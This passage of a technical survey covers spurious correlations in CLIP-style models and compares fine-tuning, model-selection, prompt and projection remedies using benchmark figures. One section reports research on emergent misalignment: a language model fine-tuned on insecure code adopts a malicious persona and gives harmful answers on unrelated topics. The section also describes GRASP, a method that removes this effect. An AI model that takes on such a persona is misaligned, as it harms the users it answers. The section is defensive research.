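Measurements of the features fit the theory only loosely. On a dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of ordinary images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. This difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is small. Training the last layer first reduced both movements to about a twentieth of their size, so some of its benefit may come from changing the encoder less.

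This remedy does not address spurious bias. A linear layer trained on skewed data can learn the shortcut, as the 7.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in the previous section shows, and the second step then starts from that layer. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* therefore considers feature distortion together with simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to rely on the simplest available features.

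### Averaging the old and new weights

Kumar and colleagues compared fine-tuning with a trained last layer. Zero-shot CLIP is harder to beat on shifted images, because training even the last layer on ImageNet makes CLIP less accurate on them. WiSE-FT, the method of Wortsman and colleagues, tries to recover the lost accuracy after fine-tuning is over. It takes the original weights $\theta_0$ and the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$ and averages them one by one:

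$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1 .$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the original model, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the fine-tuned one. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when the user has no reason to prefer another value. The result is a single set of weights, so the model is no slower to run.

Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually produces a useless network, because the output does not depend linearly on the weights. It works here because the fine-tuned network started from the pretrained one. Accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights, though no one has fully explained why.

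The table shows the percentage accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and on five shifted test sets, which include sketches, artworks and objects in unusual settings. The figures come from *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction* (Zhu, Cui and Zhang, 2024).

| Method | ImageNet | Average over five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 58.4 |
| Linear layer on frozen features | 79.3 | 55.2 |
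| End-to-end fine-tuning | 81.3 | 53.7 |
| Last layer first, then fine-tuning | 81.5 | 55.5 |
| End-to-end fine-tuning, then averaging | 82.5 | 60.6 |
| Last layer first, then fine-tuning and averaging | 82.4 | 61.2 |

Training the last layer first recovered less than half of what fine-tuning had lost on shifted images. Averaging recovered all of it and also raised ImageNet accuracy. The two goals still conflict somewhat, since the best value of $\alpha$ was 0.5 for ImageNet and 0.3 for the shifted images. Zhu, Cui and Zhang avoid choosing one value by keeping both models and weighting their predictions separately for each image. The fine-tuned model gets more weight when the image resembles training images that only it classified correctly. This raised the shifted average from 60.6% to 61.8%, but it requires running two models.

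Averaging is riskier when the purpose of fine-tuning was to remove a bias, because it brings part of the bias back. Take the landbird over water from the first section, whose embedding is 0.7 water + 0.3 landbird. The zero-shot weights for "waterbird" are 0.4 for water and 0.6 for the bird. Suppose that fine-tuning on balanced data changes them to 0.1 and 0.9. A positive score means "waterbird", which is wrong:

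- original weights: 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.10
- fine-tuned weights: 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.9 = −0.20
- average with $\alpha = 0.5$: 0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 0.75 = −0.05

The averaged model still classifies the bird correctly, but with a quarter of the fine-tuned model's margin. For any $\alpha$ below one third, it would classify the bird as a waterbird again. A user who averages after removing a bias should therefore choose $\alpha$ by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels. Averaging also doesn't remove the practical burdens of fine-tuning, since someone has to fine-tune the model first.

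### Distillation from the model's own training path

Another way to limit the loss is to hold the model back during training. In self-distillation, an earlier version of the model acts as a teacher, and the loss includes a penalty when the outputs of the model in training differ from the teacher's. Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, worked out for a linear version of CLIP what this changes. Plain fine-tuning keeps the old weights in directions that the training images do not cover and replaces them completely in the directions that they do. With the original model as a fixed teacher and a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the weights in the covered directions become a mixture:

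$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,(\text{old weights}) + \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,(\text{new solution}).$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the model stops halfway to the new solution. Many methods instead make the teacher a moving average of the model's weights that favours recent ones. The model can then learn the task fully, but as training converges, the teacher becomes almost identical to the model and the penalty disappears.

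TRACER uses a teacher that averages the model's weights over training so far. The earliest and latest weights count most in this average, so the teacher follows the model while staying partly tied to the original weights. In experiments with three CLIP encoders, TRACER consistently improved accuracy on shifted images. It also improved calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

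Asadollahzadeh and colleagues also prove "bias-free" convergence, meaning that the model reaches the solution implied by the training data in the covered directions, not that it avoids spurious bias. If 95% of the waterbirds in those data are on water, that solution can use water as a cue. TRACER protects knowledge that fine-tuning would otherwise overwrite, but the user still needs another method to prevent a shortcut. TRACER also requires labels, access to the weights and extra computation for the teacher.

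### Loss of other abilities

Distribution shift changes the images but not the classes. Fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to do unrelated tasks. Mukhoti and colleagues measured this by fine-tuning CLIP ViT-B/32 on one dataset and testing it on others.

After ordinary end-to-end training on German traffic signs, zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 41.6 points. The average fall across eight other datasets was 23.9 points. Accuracy rose only on house numbers, by 2.7 points.

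Part of this loss comes from a mismatch between the two encoders. Fine-tuning changes the image encoder but not the text encoder, so image embeddings can move away from the prompts that used to match them. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore trained a new linear layer on the image encoder's features for each test dataset, before and after fine-tuning. By this measure, accuracy fell by only 12.5 points on CIFAR-10 and by 5.9 on average over the eight datasets. Much of the information was still in the features, but extracting it requires labelled images for each task, so this is little help to someone who wants to use the model out of the box.

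The loss varies with the fine-tuning data and the model. Fine-tuning on images of house numbers lowered linear-layer accuracy on other datasets by an average of 11.1 points, while fine-tuning on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, lowered it by only 1.3. Larger models lost less in every family that Mukhoti and colleagues tested.

Their remedy, LDIFS, adds a penalty when the features of the training images move away from their original values:

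$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert \Phi_\theta(x_i) - \Phi_{\theta_0}(x_i)\big\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\Phi$ collects features from five depths of the network, because preserving only the final features was not enough. The method uses only the images in the fine-tuning set. Ordinary fine-tuning on satellite images lowered zero-shot accuracy on the eight other datasets by an average of 14.9 points. Fine-tuning with LDIFS raised it by an average of 1.6 points, and accuracy on the satellite images dropped by only 0.2 points.

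Ilharco and colleagues use weight averaging for the same purpose and choose $\alpha$ with validation images from both the new task and an old one. On nine tasks where zero-shot CLIP did poorly, their method, PAINT, raised the accuracy of ViT-L/14 by 15 to 60 points and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. Training on half of the classes in a satellite dataset also raised accuracy on the other half by 7.3 points, a gain that could not be measured in a model with a fixed set of outputs.

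The results were weaker for small models that learned one task after another. When ViT-B/32 learned the nine tasks in sequence without averaging, its combined accuracy on old and new tasks ended 4.6 points below the original model's. Averaging after each task turned this into a gain of 11 points, but did not fully prevent forgetting. Mukhoti and colleagues also found that averaging removed only part of the damage. After training on house numbers, averaging reduced the mean loss on five other datasets from 11.0 to 7.2 points. They chose $\alpha$ only for accuracy on the new task, which probably explains part of the difference from PAINT.

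Remedies that keep a model close to its original state can also preserve its biases. Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) object in *Dual Risk Minimization* that most of these methods do little to select which features they preserve. A penalty such as LDIFS protects CLIP's association between water and waterbirds along with its knowledge of birds. They instead use the language model GPT-4 to describe only the visible features of each class, leaving out its usual surroundings. CLIP's match between these descriptions and the images then provides a second training target. With the largest CLIP model, this method scored 51.8 on a benchmark of shifted wildlife photographs, compared with 47.1 for the best earlier method. It still requires labelled images and end-to-end training.

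### Old shortcuts can survive

Fine-tuning for accuracy does not penalize a shortcut that works on the training data. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) looked for such a shortcut in a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They ran the model on 200 chest X-rays, many with text such as a hospital label in the corner. The model has 144 attention heads, each of which determines how much information to take from each patch of the image. One head placed up to a third of its attention on a single patch containing text.

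Muhumuza and Kalenzi counted an image as triggering this head if the corner received more than twice as much attention as the lungs. By this rule, 123 of the 200 images triggered it. To check that the text was responsible, they painted over it with realistic tissue. Attention to the lungs then rose by about half in the images that had triggered the head and stayed the same in the others.

They then fine-tuned all twelve layers for 15 epochs (passes through the training data). Of the 123 images that had triggered the head, 121 still did, and four others began to, which raised the share among all 200 images from 61.5% to 62.5%. When they updated only the last two layers, 122 of the 123 still triggered the head.

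This is good evidence that an attention pattern can survive fine-tuning, but weaker evidence about diagnoses. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched off the head in a classifier that others had fine-tuned on X-rays, 4.9% of predictions changed among images that triggered it and 5.2% among the rest. Switching off three suspicious heads together did not disproportionately affect the triggering images either. They conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information, but the results fit equally well with the simpler explanation that the text had little effect on the predictions. Testing the model on X-rays from hospitals with different labels would help decide between the two explanations. The model was also not CLIP, and its training did not include any method that gives rare groups more weight.

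### New shortcuts from the fine-tuning data

Training for accuracy can also strengthen a model's reliance on a shortcut in a dataset it was not trained on. *StarFT* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) started from a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet with CLIP's original contrastive loss. This form of fine-tuning keeps the text interface and usually does well on shifted images. On Waterbirds, however, the fine-tuned model was less accurate than the original CLIP on both rare groups.

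StarFT adds a penalty that discourages the model from learning more about such cues. A language model first lists likely spurious features, such as background, texture and image resolution, and then gives examples of each. StarFT attaches these to the class prompts, which produces captions like "a photo of a tench in the mountains". For each training image, it computes how the model divides probability among the captions of the *wrong* classes. The fine-tuned model's distribution $q_i$ should stay close to the original model's $\tilde q_i$:

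$$L = L_{\text{contrastive}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tilde q_i \,\Vert\, q_i\big).$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they differ more. Leaving out the correct class lets the model keep learning that class while the penalty limits its response to the added cues.

With CLIP ViT-B/16, StarFT reached 82.9% on ImageNet and averaged 64.4% on four shifted test sets, compared with 81.3% and 59.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. On Waterbirds, StarFT raised worst-group accuracy by 14.3 points and average accuracy by 3.0 without training on any Waterbirds images, while other robust fine-tuning methods made the results worse.

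The Waterbirds gain is larger than the method's design would suggest. The penalty uses the original CLIP's response to spurious text as its target, so it can prevent new reliance on the background but has no obvious way to remove existing reliance. The model may have become better at recognising birds, since ImageNet includes many bird species. StarFT still needs a labelled dataset and access to the weights, and it does not directly protect against cues that the language model does not list.

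In language models, the unwanted feature can be a manner of speaking. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain this as a kind of shortcut learning. The training examples came from a process that imitated a programmer hiding flaws on purpose, so every example combined the coding task with a malicious persona. A language model's answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ depends on which persona $p$ it adopts:

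$$P(y\mid x) = \sum_p P(y\mid x,p)\,P(p\mid x).$$

If training raises the probability of the malicious persona for every prompt, the persona also appears in answers about history or personal advice. A control experiment by Betley and colleagues supports this account. Training on the same insecure code, presented as teaching material, did not produce the broad misbehaviour, so the code alone cannot have caused it.

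Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assume that the persona pushes the weights in much the same direction in every example, while a varied task pushes them in many directions. The largest single direction in the weight change should then belong to the persona. Their method, GRASP, uses this in three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way with LoRA, which trains a small addition to each of several weight matrices.
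2. For each matrix, find the strongest direction in the learned change. It consists of an output vector $u$ and an input vector $v$, both of length one.
3. Discard the trained additions and start again. At every step, remove that direction from the gradient $g$ before updating the weights:

$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g, uv^\top\rangle\,uv^\top .$$

Here $\langle g, uv^\top\rangle$ measures how much of the gradient lies along the direction. For example, if $u$ and $v$ are both $(1, 0)$, the method sets the top-left entry of the gradient to zero and leaves the other entries unchanged. Training therefore leaves the weights' component along that direction at its pretrained value.

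In a coding model with 32 billion parameters, GRASP removed all the measured misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code and kept 98% of the task performance that ordinary fine-tuning achieved. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold. In a third experiment, fine-tuning on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit posts made the model's answers on unrelated political topics drift to the right. GRASP cut this drift by more than half and improved the financial advice.

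Unlike most other methods, GRASP does not require the user to name or label the unwanted feature in advance. But it removes the strongest direction whatever that direction represents. If the task is narrow or the persona weak, the direction may represent the task, so Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that someone inspect it before removing it. GRASP also requires training the model twice and having access to its weights. Because it preserves what the model learned before fine-tuning, it would not remove an association from pretraining, such as CLIP's association between water and waterbirds.

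### When the aim is to remove a bias

There is much less evidence on the side effects of fine-tuning that removes a bias, but Ilharco and colleagues tested one case. Written words in a picture can mislead CLIP, which may label a cat as a dog if the word "dog" is on a note beside it. They printed wrong class names onto photographs of scenes, fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14 to classify the scenes correctly, and averaged the old and new weights. On 110 real photographs of objects with misleading notes, accuracy rose by 41 points, although the training classes included none of those objects. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one point.

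Qwen lost much more after the SpuriVerse training, dropping 14 points on ordinary questions. The two results are hard to compare because the models and tests differ and the SpuriVerse training did not include weight averaging. Ilharco and colleagues also chose $\alpha$ partly by accuracy on ordinary images, so checking a model's old abilities while choosing the settings may matter as much as the method itself.

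A small loss on ImageNet also does not rule out a larger one on other tasks. Training a model to ignore written words could make it worse at reading them, and ImageNet hardly tests reading. Anyone who fine-tunes a bias away should test the model on tasks where the unwanted cue is the right answer, such as naming the background of a picture or reading a sign.

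## Choosing another pretrained model or another prompt

A user who wants to avoid fine-tuning can still choose a different pretrained model or word the classes differently in the prompt.

### Model size and robustness in 194 models

In July 2026, Sarridis and colleagues published the largest comparison of models so far. They tested 194 models zero-shot on ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars. The models came from OpenCLIP, a public collection of CLIP-style models. They ranged from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and between them used 24 training datasets. For UrbanCars, the prompts named types of car, such as "sedan" and "pickup", because the words "urban" and "country" would also have matched the backgrounds.

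The table shows Spearman correlations across the models. The correlation between size and accuracy, for instance, is 1 if ranking the models by either one gives the same order, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of the training dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
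| Image resolution | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

ImageNet accuracy, which people often use to choose a model, is a poor predictor of performance on UrbanCars. The two models from the first section that scored 31.2% and 86.4% on UrbanCars differ by only 0.1 points in ImageNet accuracy. A third model has a higher ImageNet accuracy than either, at 85.0%, but scored 73.6% on UrbanCars.

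Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at using context, which helps only when the context is right. The correlation between parameter count and accuracy was 0.52 on UrbanCars images where the background and the object both match the car, and 0.16 where neither does. For dataset size, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.54. The near-zero correlation in the table also depends on the prompts. When they repeated the test with 80 prompt templates, the correlation between parameter count and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19, and the correlation for dataset size rose from 0.41 to 0.49.

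Public models differ in many ways at once, so these correlations can't show what causes robustness. Sarridis and colleagues therefore also compared models that differed in size but shared the same family, training data, image resolution and patch size (the size of the squares the model cuts an image into). They found 11 groups of such models, which gave 26 pairs. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 pairs, by 2.6 points on average. Its worst-group accuracy was lower on average, by 0.6 points on CelebA and 4.2 points on UrbanCars.

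They conclude that scaling up reduces worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, but the evidence is weak. The larger model was better in 12 pairs and worse in 13, with differences ranging from a loss of 48 points to a gain of 35. Many pairs also share a model, so there are fewer than 26 independent results. Chance could easily produce the average difference of −4.2 points. The results do show that a larger model can be much better or much worse than a smaller one from the same family. In all five comparisons between a base and a large model from Google's SigLIP and SigLIP2 families, the large model was worse, by 10 to 48 points.

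Patch size had a more consistent effect. Increasing it from 16 to 32 pixels lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars in six of seven matched pairs, with an average drop of 6.8 points across all seven. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by 1.6 points on average. Small patches may matter more when the misleading object is a small part of the scene.

### Curated data and more data

Some developers filter their training data to keep only images with well-matched text. On UrbanCars, models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset of about two billion image-text pairs, had an average worst-group accuracy of 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B. Sarridis and colleagues, who class CommonCrawl-2.5B as unfiltered, attribute the gap to curation alone.

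Their other averages do not support this. DFN-2B is also curated and about as large, but its models averaged 62.8%. Models trained on MetaCLIP2-2.5B, another curated dataset, averaged 49.7%, less than those trained on the unfiltered one. At one billion pairs, the filtered DataComp-1B and the unfiltered CommonPool-1B both averaged 62.0%. DFNDR-2B's developers also added the outputs of other models to the data, so it differs from DFN-2B in more than filtering. The averages also cover different model designs. The 25-point gap is therefore a poor estimate of what filtering would do for a given model.

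*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of dataset size by training SigLIP models on 100 billion image-text pairs and on random subsets of one and ten billion, with the same amount of computation each time. More data narrowed the differences in accuracy between regions and between income levels, but had no effect on the models' associations between gender and occupation.

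This fits Peng and colleagues' account in the first section, in which the bias depends on how often two things occur together relative to chance. A random subset has about the same proportions as the full dataset, so more data from the same source should give the model the same associations. However, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues did not test backgrounds. Similarly, in *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), models trained on random subsets of one dataset, some with only 1% of the data, all showed the same relation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted images. The correlation of 0.41 on UrbanCars may therefore reflect other differences between large and small datasets, such as their sources.

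Results on real photographs are more favourable to large models. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built CounterAnimal, a set of about 13,000 wildlife photographs of 45 kinds of animal. For each animal, they compared a background on which a CLIP model did well with one on which it did badly. That model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass.

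Among models trained on LAION-2B, the average loss on the harder backgrounds fell from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for the largest model. Training ViT-B/16 on five times as much data from the same collection made little difference, with a loss of 20.9 points for LAION-400M and 20.0 for LAION-2B. ViT-B/16 lost 14.4 points when trained on the curated DFN-2B.

The findings on model size conflict less than they seem to. CounterAnimal varies only the background, and on UrbanCars images where only the background is misleading, parameter count also correlated clearly with accuracy (0.49). It is also uncertain how much of the accuracy loss on CounterAnimal comes from the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) argues that confusion between similar classes can also lower accuracy, and *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that background cues alone cannot explain the gaps.

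A dataset that helps with backgrounds can make other biases worse. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, tested 131 CLIP models for associations such as a link between a social group and pleasant words or images. The choice of training dataset predicted the strength of these associations, while model size, design and dataset size did not. The DFN datasets had the strongest link to bias of any tested. But DFN-5B gave the highest average worst-group accuracy on CelebA and the second highest on UrbanCars.

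A user therefore has to test candidate models on the bias in question. Small models are worth including, since one base-size SigLIP2 model reached 87.2% on CelebA and 83.2% on UrbanCars, and only six of the 194 models were in the top 20 on both. The top scores are probably somewhat too high, because picking the best of 194 models on a test set as small as that of UrbanCars selects partly for luck.

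### Naming the background in the prompt

A user can instruct a chat model to ignore the background, but CLIP only compares an image with descriptions. The user can still include the background in those descriptions. Adila and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds with four prompts: "waterbird with water background", "waterbird with land background", and the same two for landbirds. CLIP predicts the bird named in the prompt that best matches the image.

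In theory, this cancels the effect of the background. Take the landbird over water from the first section, with the embedding 0.7 water + 0.3 landbird, and suppose that each prompt gives equal weight to the bird and the background. The scores are

- landbird, water: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50
- waterbird, water: 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.20
- landbird, land: −0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.20
- waterbird, land: −0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.50

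and the prediction is "landbird", which is correct. The water adds the same amount to both prompts that mention it, so the bird decides between them. This requires the text encoder to represent all four combinations equally well, including those that were rare in its training data.

In practice, it often made the results worse. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. ALIGN and AltCLIP are models similar to CLIP.

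| Model | Waterbirds, class only | Waterbirds, with background | CelebA, class only | CelebA, with gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.9 | 43.5 | 72.7 | 74.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.3 | 10.4 | 74.3 | 68.9 |
| ALIGN | 50.3 | 5.8 | 77.2 | 67.4 |
| AltCLIP | 35.8 | 29.4 | 79.7 | 79.0 |

A large drop in worst-group accuracy does not always lower average accuracy. ALIGN's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 44.5 points, while its average rose from 72.0% to 72.5%.

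The effect of naming the group also depends on the starting score. For ViT-L/14 on CelebA, naming the group lowered the score here but greatly raised it for Zhu and colleagues, who started from a much lower score with class-only prompts. Their score with the group named, 66.9%, is close to the 68.9% in the table, so the results differ mainly for the class-only prompts.

Even words that do not describe the class can matter. *Decoupling Template Bias in CLIP* (2025) studied templates, which are prompts with a gap for the class name, such as "a photo of a", and found that accuracy on satellite images correlated with the similarity between an image and the template itself. The class name may matter more. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) reports that its correction method was largely insensitive to the template, but that more specific descriptions of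 the object consistently improved worst-group accuracy. The name "waterbird" may itself draw the prompt towards the background because it contains the word "water".

### PerceptionCLIP: infer the context, then classify

An, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *PerceptionCLIP*, use similar prompts but combine all the scores instead of taking only the highest. Let $s(y,z)$ be the similarity between the image $x$ and a prompt for class $y$ in context $z$, such as "a photo of a landbird, on water". The method has two steps:

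1. Estimate how likely each context is:
$$\hat p(z\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{y} e^{s(y,z)/\tau}}{\sum_{z'}\sum_{y} e^{s(y,z')/\tau}}.$$
2. Compute the class probabilities within each context, then average them using those estimates as weights:
$$p(y\mid x,z)=\frac{e^{s(y,z)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{s(y',z)}},\qquad \hat y=\arg\max_y\sum_z p(y\mid x,z)\,\hat p(z\mid x).$$

The parameter $\tau$ controls how heavily the method relies on CLIP's estimates of the context. A value above 1 makes these estimates more even. At $\tau=1$, the two steps reduce to summing $e^{s(y,z)}$ over the contexts for each class and picking the class with the largest sum.

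To test whether CLIP can recognise a context, An and colleagues applied changes such as rotation, blur or artificial snow to half of the ImageNet images. CLIP could tell whether an image had been changed about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Naming the correct context in the prompt raised classification accuracy by 1.16 points on average. But adding a random string of characters raised it by 0.64 points, and naming the wrong context raised it by 0.57. About half of the gain therefore came from something other than knowing the context.

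The results on Waterbirds were mixed. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, first without a context, then with "on land" and "on water", and finally with a longer list that includes backgrounds such as a forest.

| Model | No context | Land or water | Longer list |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 16.07 | 16.07 | 35.71 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 47.28 | 66.07 | 60.33 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 26.79 | 16.07 | 41.07 |
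| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 44.64 | 44.94 | 61.12 |

The longer list improved all four models, by 13 to 20 points. With only two backgrounds, one model improved greatly, one got worse and two hardly changed. The longer list also lowered the average accuracy of ViT-B/32 from 87.3% to 78.6%. On CelebA, adding gender lowered the worst-group accuracy of ViT-L/14 from 77.4% to 74.3%, while adding gender, age and race raised it to 80.8%.

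Eight of the twelve figures in the table are exact multiples of 1/56, and the *training* set has 56 images of waterbirds on land, so An and colleagues appear to have used the training images for this test. This gives zero-shot CLIP no unfair advantage, because it had not been trained on the benchmark, but each image in that group changes the accuracy by 1.8 points. The gain for ResNet-50 is 11 more correct images. The choice of images and the wording of the prompts may help explain why An and colleagues report a class-only score of 47.3% for ViT-B/32, while Adila and colleagues report 27.9%.

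PerceptionCLIP needs no labels or training, but someone has to list the relevant contexts, which a language model can help with. An and colleagues also list the method's sensitivity to wording as a limitation.

### SAGE: pick the template that separates the classes most

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, a paper presented at the AAAI conference, avoid having to name the bias. Their method starts with 80 general templates, such as "a bright photo of a" and "a sketch of a", and chooses one separately for each image. Let $v$ be the image embedding and $u_i^j$ the embedding of class $i$ in template $j$. The separation score is the difference between the highest and lowest class similarities:

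$$\sigma_j=\max_i\cos(v,u_i^j)-\min_i\cos(v,u_i^j).$$

SAGE classifies the image using the template with the highest $\sigma_j$. It can also average the similarities from several of the highest-scoring templates, but by default it uses only one.

Ye and colleagues argue that a biased template inflates the similarity score of the wrong class, bringing it close to that of the correct class. A less biased template should lower the wrong class's score while keeping the correct class's score high, which widens the gap. On CelebA, templates with higher separation scores tended to have higher worst-group accuracy for all five models tested.

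The argument assumes that the correct class is ahead or nearly so. With two classes, $\sigma_j$ is just the size of the gap and does not depend on which class is ahead. In the example of the landbird over water, suppose that a template gives weight $w$ to the background and $1-w$ to the bird. The waterbird score minus the landbird score is then

$$2\,\big[0.7w-0.3(1-w)\big]=2(w-0.3).$$

A template with $w=0.4$ gives a gap of 0.2 in favour of the wrong class, and one with $w=0.1$ gives a gap of 0.4 in favour of the correct class. SAGE would choose the template with $w=0.1$ and classify the bird correctly. But a template with $w=0.8$ gives a gap of 1.0 in favour of the wrong class, and if it is among the candidates, SAGE would choose it. Even a template that ignored the background completely would give a gap of only 0.6, so any template with $w$ above 0.6 would win. (Scaling the embeddings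 to length one would not reverse these choices.)

Ye and colleagues' theorem points to the same problem. To prove that a biased model predicts the wrong class, they assume the probability of the correct class is close to zero. That implies a wide gap, but their argument for SAGE requires a narrow one.

The results are better than one might expect from this objection. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) on Waterbirds. The random column shows the average of three runs, each with one randomly chosen template.

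| Model | Plain zero-shot | Random template | All 80 averaged | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 41.0 | 45.8 | 48.4 | 41.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.5 | 34.2 | 23.5 | 46.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.6 | 39.6 | 33.3 | 47.8 |
| ALIGN | 50.0 | 46.6 | 46.1 | 47.0 |
| AltCLIP | 37.2 | 34.1 | 29.6 | 42.6 |
| Average | 36.7 | 40.1 | 36.2 | 44.9 |

SAGE was 8.2 points better than plain zero-shot classification on average, but only 4.8 points better than a random template. For ViT-L/14, a random template gave more than half of the gain. SAGE was worse than a random template for ResNet-50 and worse than plain zero-shot classification for ALIGN. All five of SAGE's scores are below the 50% expected from guessing.

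On CelebA, SAGE averaged 80.6%, compared with 75.3% for plain zero-shot classification and 74.9% for a random template, and it outperformed both for every model. It also raised the average on two datasets with several classes and different image styles or sources, from 75.5% to 81.9% on PACS and from 23.0% to 33.8% on VLCS.

With more than two classes, the separation score has another weakness, because it depends on the lowest similarity. Suppose one template gives three classes similarities of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.28, 0.20 and 0.15. SAGE selects the first template because its lowest similarity is only 0.05, even though that template barely separates the top two classes.

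Ye and colleagues also found that SAGE chose one template for the great majority of images in each dataset. On Waterbirds with ViT-B/32, the most frequent choice was "a bright photo of a". They suggest that this neutral wording directs attention to the bird. But SAGE can also choose a template often because its class embeddings lie far apart for every image, whether that difference reflects the bird or the water.

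## Removing bias directions from embeddings

Editing embeddings is a more direct way to remove a bias than rewording a prompt, where the user cannot control which associations the new words add to the class embedding. If a direction in embedding space separates land backgrounds from water backgrounds, for example, the user can remove that direction and classify with what remains.

The basic operation is projection. For an embedding $x$ and a bias direction $v$, it subtracts the part of $x$ that lies along $v$:

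$$x' = x - \frac{\langle x, v\rangle}{\langle v, v\rangle}\,v .$$

The result has an inner product of zero with $v$. The landbird over water from the first section had the embedding 0.7 water + 0.3 landbird. Removing the pure water direction leaves 0.3 landbird, which scores 0.18 for "landbird" and −0.18 for "waterbird", so the prediction is now correct. To remove several directions at once, the user puts them in the columns of a matrix $A$ and multiplies the embedding by

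$$P = I - A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top .$$

Project-Probe-Aggregate uses the same formula to remove the class and keep the bias. Here the aim is the reverse.

If $P$ is the orthogonal projection that removes the bias direction, applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, so $\langle Px, Pt\rangle = \langle x, Pt\rangle$ for an image embedding $x$ and a prompt embedding $t$. Classification therefore requires correcting only the few prompt embeddings, but finding the right direction to remove is hard.

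### Correcting only the class prompts

In *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023) described the bias in words and used CLIP's text encoder to get the bias directions. For Waterbirds, they wrote eight prompts that mention only a background, such as "This is a picture of a forest" and "This is a picture of an ocean". Each of CLIP's class prompts was more similar to its matching background. The landbird prompt had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with land and 0.66 with water, while the waterbird prompt had 0.65 with land and 0.70 with water. They put the background embeddings into $A$ and projected them out of the class prompts.

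This plain projection did not work reliably, and they suggest that a few prompts describe a background too imprecisely. They therefore added a calibration step. It uses pairs of prompts that name the same class in different settings, such as "a landbird in the forest" and "a landbird in the ocean". After a good correction, the two embeddings in a pair should be almost equal. With $P_0$ for the plain projection and $\mathcal S$ for the set of pairs, they look for the matrix that minimises

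$$\lVert P-P_0\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal S}\lVert Pz_i-Pz_j\rVert^2 .$$

The solution needs no training, because it has a closed form. For each pair, let $d$ be the difference between its two embeddings, and let $M$ be the average of $dd^\top$ over all pairs. Then

$$P^*=P_0\,(I+\lambda M)^{-1}.$$

With a single pair, the new factor divides the component along $d$ by $1+\lambda\lVert d\rVert^2$. Chuang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1,000, so if $d$ has length 0.5, the component shrinks by a factor of 251, and calibration is almost a second projection. This second step removes the change from forest to ocean for a particular bird, whereas the first projection removes the forest and the ocean themselves.

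The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Model and benchmark | Zero-shot | Plain projection | With calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 39.6 (77.3) | 48.1 (83.6) | 74.0 (78.7) |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 75.9 (82.3) | 61.4 (86.4) | 82.2 (84.4) |
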